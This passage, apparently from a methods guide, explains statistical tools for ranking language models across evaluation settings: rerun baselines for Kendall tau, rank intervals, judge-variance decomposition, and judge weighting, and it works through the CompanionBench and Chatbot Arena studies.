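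A researcher can use these results to sort each pair of models into one of three groups. The order holds if one model is significantly ahead on average and no setting's interval includes a lead for the other model larger than the margin. The order reverses if each model is significantly ahead in at least one setting. The threshold for significance should be stricter when there are many settings, because each one adds another chance of a false reversal. Otherwise the pair is unresolved. With a margin of five points, A and B are unresolved, because B could be ahead by as much as 10 points in setting 2. If the measured gap there stayed at −1, ruling out a lead of more than five points for B would take about 1,100 rollouts per model.

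### The tau to expect from a rerun

A tau of 0.67 between model rankings from short and long conversations is weak evidence that length matters until we know what tau would be between two runs of the short conversations.

That value depends on how close the models are. Let p be the probability that a single run puts a given pair of models in the correct order. Two independent runs agree on the pair with probability p² + (1 − p)² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference is (2p − 1)², so

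expected tau between two runs = average of (2p − 1)² over all pairs

If four models have true rates of 20%, 24%, 28% and 32%, and each gets 200 separate rollouts, the probability that a run puts two neighbouring models in the right order is between 0.81 and 0.83. For the lowest and highest models, it is 0.997. The expected tau between two runs of the same setting is 0.66. A tau of 0.67 between two settings means that one of the six pairs has changed order, which is about what a rerun of the same setting would give.

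In practice nobody knows the true rates, so the researcher has to estimate the comparison value by rerunning the evaluation or resampling the scenarios. *Benchmark^2* (2026) defines a stability score this way, as the average tau between rankings from 100 random resamples of a benchmark's questions. It calls a score above 0.7 high and one below 0.5 low. The value itself is more useful than these labels, because comparing it with the agreement between settings shows how much lower that agreement is. Resampling tends to overstate the agreement somewhat, because it treats the measured gaps between models as the true ones, and chance usually makes measured gaps too wide.

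The comparison value has to come from repeating everything that differs between the settings. If only the judge changes, running the old judge again on the same transcripts is enough. In Ayyagari's study, repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average tau of 0.90, so the 0.78 between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is a drop of 0.12 from that value, rather than the 0.22 from perfect agreement. If the conversations change as well, the rerun needs new conversations.

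The same goes for W, and the number of reruns should match the number of settings because the W expected by chance depends on that number. If one of four models always comes last, W across settings is at least 0.60 however the other three are ranked. Comparing it with W across reruns accounts for this, because that model raises the agreement between reruns too. Few researchers could make this comparison from published results. Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with an LLM judge found that only about one in five stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

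### An interval for each rank

A researcher can also report the range of ranks that the data allow for each model. If rank 1 is the highest rate, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models with significantly higher rates. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number with significantly lower rates. In the earlier example of three models with rates of 20%, 26% and 32%, only the gap between 20% and 32% was significant. The model at 32% could be first or second, the model at 20% could be second or third, and the model at 26% could hold any of the three ranks.

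Resampling the scenarios is a simpler method, but it often gives wrong intervals. It involves drawing many resamples, ranking the models on each one and taking the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were truly tied, compared with 98% for the counting method. If chance puts one of two tied models ahead in the original sample, that model also leads in most resamples. This matters for behavioural evaluations, where ties at zero are common.

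Resampling helps decide which gaps are significant. For each resample, the evaluator measures how far every pair's gap has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and records the largest movement. The value that this largest movement exceeds in only 5% of resamples replaces the usual threshold of 1.96, to correct for testing many pairs at once. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) builds rank intervals this way with the Romano–Wolf procedure. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair's order "resolved" if the interval for the gap excludes zero and "unresolved" otherwise, and derives its ranges of ranks from those labels.

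Each resample should draw one set of scenarios and score every model on it, so that comparisons between models stay paired. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) did this 10,000 times in an audit of its own evaluation. The four models in the middle of the table kept their listed ranks in only 27% to 48% of the usable resamples. A different but equally defensible analysis of the same data also changed three models' ranks, so the plan should specify the analysis too.

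A result's scope depends on what the researcher resamples. In the study of MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini analysed the same answers in several ways. When they treated every answer as an independent observation, they could clearly separate the models. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a larger population, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. When they treated the 100 wordings as the sample, they could separate the models about as clearly as with single answers, so the choice of subject affected the ranking more than the wording did.

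In a behavioural evaluation, resampling individual rollouts supports claims only about the scenarios tested. Resampling base scenarios together with all their variants supports claims about other scenarios from the same seed file. Claims about other seed files require testing several seed files. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors are 40% to 60% too small because they leave out variation between judges and phrasings.

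### Whether to buy scenarios, judges or repeats

If too many pairs are unresolved, the researcher has to decide what kind of data to collect more of. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, can guide this decision by splitting the variation in scores by source. In education, it is usually used to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from the pupils and how much from the examiners or the choice of questions. Anand applies the same method with language models in place of pupils.

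Only variation that affects some models more than others puts the ranking at risk. For an average over S scenarios, J judges and R runs of each judge, its variance is

error variance = V(model × scenario)/S + V(model × judge)/J + V(model × scenario × judge)/(S × J) + V(residual)/(S × J × R)

The first term covers models that do unusually well or badly on particular scenarios. With one conversation per scenario, it also includes the randomness in the model's replies. The second term covers judges that are harsher on some models than on others. The third covers judges that treat one model differently on particular scenarios. The residual is the variation between repeated scores from the same judge.

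Adding scenarios reduces every term except the one for model and judge, and adding judges reduces every term except the one for model and scenario. Repeating the same judge's scoring reduces only the residual. The figures below are invented and assume variances of 0.06, 0.0009, 0.02 and 0.08 for the four terms, with rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Standard error of one model's score | Gap that just reaches significance |
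|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one judge, one run | 5.0 points | 13.9 points |
| 200 scenarios | 4.1 | 11.4 |
| Two judges | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Two runs of the judge | 4.6 | 12.7 |
| Unlimited scenarios, one judge | 3.0 | 8.3 |

Doubling the judges helps slightly more than doubling the scenarios and is much cheaper. The last row shows that with only one judge, a gap of less than 8.3 points can't be significant as a claim about judges in general, however many scenarios are used. The figures in the last column are optimistic for planning, because a study would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time.

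Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments of several dozen systems, most of them models with different prompts. He measures reliability as the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, and treats 0.8 as the conventional minimum. When judges came from a pool of six current models and used a general scoring scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.80 on MT-Bench, 0.83 on AlpacaEval or 0.92 on Arena-Hard, however many questions were used. Reaching 0.8 with 30 MT-Bench questions took five judges.

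These limits depend heavily on how the judges score. When Anand replaced the general scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3 (both figures come from a pool of eight judges, including some weaker ones). When judges chose the better of two answers, the single-judge limit rose to 0.986, because the judges hardly disagreed about which systems were better. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so this method requires judging each pair in both orders.

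The reliability figure also depends on which models are in the ranking. Adding one very bad model raises the figure without making two close models any easier to separate. The smallest detectable gap doesn't have this flaw, and Anand could estimate it much more precisely.

The same decomposition works for evaluators, conversation lengths or sets of seed examples. Two or three evaluators are too few to estimate well how much the gaps between models vary from one evaluator to another, just as three suites are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

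### Twenty-eight companions in two languages

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) ranks 28 models by how well they provide emotional companionship, and uses several of these steps to test the ranking. The test covers ten abilities, such as staying with a user's uncertainty instead of rushing to fix it. Each model had a 20-turn conversation with each of 500 simulated users in Chinese, and again in English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored all the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 scored samples of them.

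Liu and colleagues sort the models into a top group that they can't tell apart (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 in English), a dense middle and a clearly separate bottom. They count neighbouring models as tied when their 95% intervals overlap. This rule can group two models that differ significantly, because each may overlap with a third model between them. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the method treats the three judges' averages for a model as independent even though the judges read some of the same conversations.

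The Chinese and English rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.951. Liu and colleagues had the same conversations judged a second time, and the two rounds correlated at 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. If the true order were the same in both languages, this much noise would limit the correlation between them to about √(0.996 × 0.953), or 0.97. The measured 0.951 is only slightly lower, so the change of language had little effect on the overall order. This limit would probably be lower still if the second round had used new conversations instead of new judgments of the same ones.

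The correlation is high in large part because the same five models come last in both languages, far behind the rest. Among the 14 models ranked fifth to eighteenth in English, the correlation between the published scores is only about 0.72. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, ranks about fifteenth in English and about eighth in Chinese.

The scores changed more than the order. Liu and colleagues report significant shifts for 22 of the 28 models, and the shifts differed widely between models. GPT-4o led an older Doubao role-play model by 1.55 points in English and by 0.08 in Chinese. The two models ranked 27th and 28th in both languages, so a ranking can survive a large model-by-setting interaction if the models' scores are far enough apart.

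Liu and colleagues also compared the full ranking with rankings from groups of similar users or topics. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.996, and the lowest came from groups of 20 to 24 users. They attribute the low values to small samples, which is supported by the correlation rising with group size. A more direct test would be to check whether rankings from random groups of 20 users agree any better with the full ranking.

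### Correcting for the judges

CompanionBench also shows how excluding judges can change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strictest judge in English, giving scores about 0.95 points lower than DeepSeek's on a ten-point scale. When Liu and colleagues left out judges from each target model's own family, the strictest judge no longer scored Opus, which ranked first with 8.43 points against 8.30 for GPT-5.5. When they kept all the judges and subtracted each one's estimated severity, GPT-5.5 led by 8.27 to 8.24. That gap is far too small to establish an order, but the comparison shows that the exclusion produced Opus's lead.

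Subtracting severity handles judges that give higher or lower scores to everyone. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, correct instead for judges that are better or worse at telling models apart. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k its own parameter, γ(k). If s(i) and s(j) are the scores of two models, the probability that judge k prefers the first is

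P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j))))

A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a high γ nearly always picks the higher-scoring model. The method estimates the scores and γ values together, without human labels, and gives noisy judges less weight. In simulations, ignoring differences between judges produced intervals that missed the true scores more often as the amount of data grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

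On Chatbot Arena comparisons with ten judges, weighting the judges unequally moved GPT-4 from third place to first and raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. But GPT-4 scored 0.728, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.94, and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with almost the same interval. Equal weighting had put Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4 by 0.16, so the weighted method mainly turned Claude-v1's lead into a tie.

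The method also doesn't allow for judges that rank the models differently, which is the problem that matters most here. It assumes that all judges share the same underlying order of the models and differ only in how reliably they follow it. If one judge prefers A and another prefers B, the method treats the disagreement as noise. It weights each judge by how reliably it follows the order inferred from the whole panel, so a judge that is right when the others share a bias can lose influence. It therefore makes sense to test for a model-by-judge interaction first, and to weight the judges only if there is no sign that they rank the models differently.

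### Removing a few votes

A ranking can also depend on a few results. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the model in first place. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change.

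In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-Bench, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Rankings based on LLM judges weren't consistently more or less fragile than those based on human judges.

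This is a worst-case test. The result here shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, as an interval estimate of the gap would also have shown. It doesn't mean that the ranking is mostly noise, because removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The list of deciding votes is more useful, because a person can read them.

A behavioural evaluation can use the same check. In setting 1 of the worked example, A had the behaviour in 80 of 200 rollouts and B in 64. Removing 24 of A's 80 flagged rollouts would put A's rate below B's. With an evaluation that small, someone could read all 80 transcripts and see whether the judge had wrongly flagged 24 of them.

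### The setting that matters in use

An average over settings can hide the one setting a reader cares about. Neuhof and Benjamini raise a similar objection to leaderboards that average over tasks, because a model with a middling average may be consistently middling or may be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. If a company's customers have conversations like those in setting 2, A's average lead of 6.3 points is of little use to the company, because B was one point ahead in that setting.

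The objection is a good reason to publish the results for every setting, but a weaker reason to ignore the other settings when estimating the gap in setting 2, because the data from setting 2 alone are so imprecise that either model could be well ahead. A compromise is to move each setting's gap part of the way towards the average, and further when the gap is noisy or the settings seem to differ little. In the worked example, the gaps vary somewhat more than sampling error would predict, which suggests that the true gap has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points across settings. The best estimate for setting 2 is then a lead of about 2.8 points for A, roughly halfway between the setting's own gap of −1 and the average of 6.3. With only three settings, that standard deviation is itself very uncertain, so the company shouldn't rely on the exact figure.

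For a dangerous behaviour, one might prefer to rank models by their rate in their worst setting, which is 42% for A and 36% for B. But noise tends to inflate the highest of several measured rates. If a model's true rate were 35% in all three settings, with 200 rollouts in each, its highest measured rate would be about three points too high on average. The ranking is therefore fair only if every model is tested in the same number of settings with the same number of rollouts.

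Many readers don't know which setting will resemble their own use. Neuhof and Benjamini give a prediction interval for a model's rank on a new task, based on how its rank varies across the tasks already tested, and the same method would work for settings. With a 5% allowance for errors within settings, a 90% guarantee takes at least 39 settings, and three settings can't support a useful interval with a guarantee above 45%. The method also assumes that the tested settings are a random sample of those the reader might meet, which isn't true when a researcher picks them. A company that knows how it will use the model would learn more by running its remaining rollouts in the setting that matches that use.
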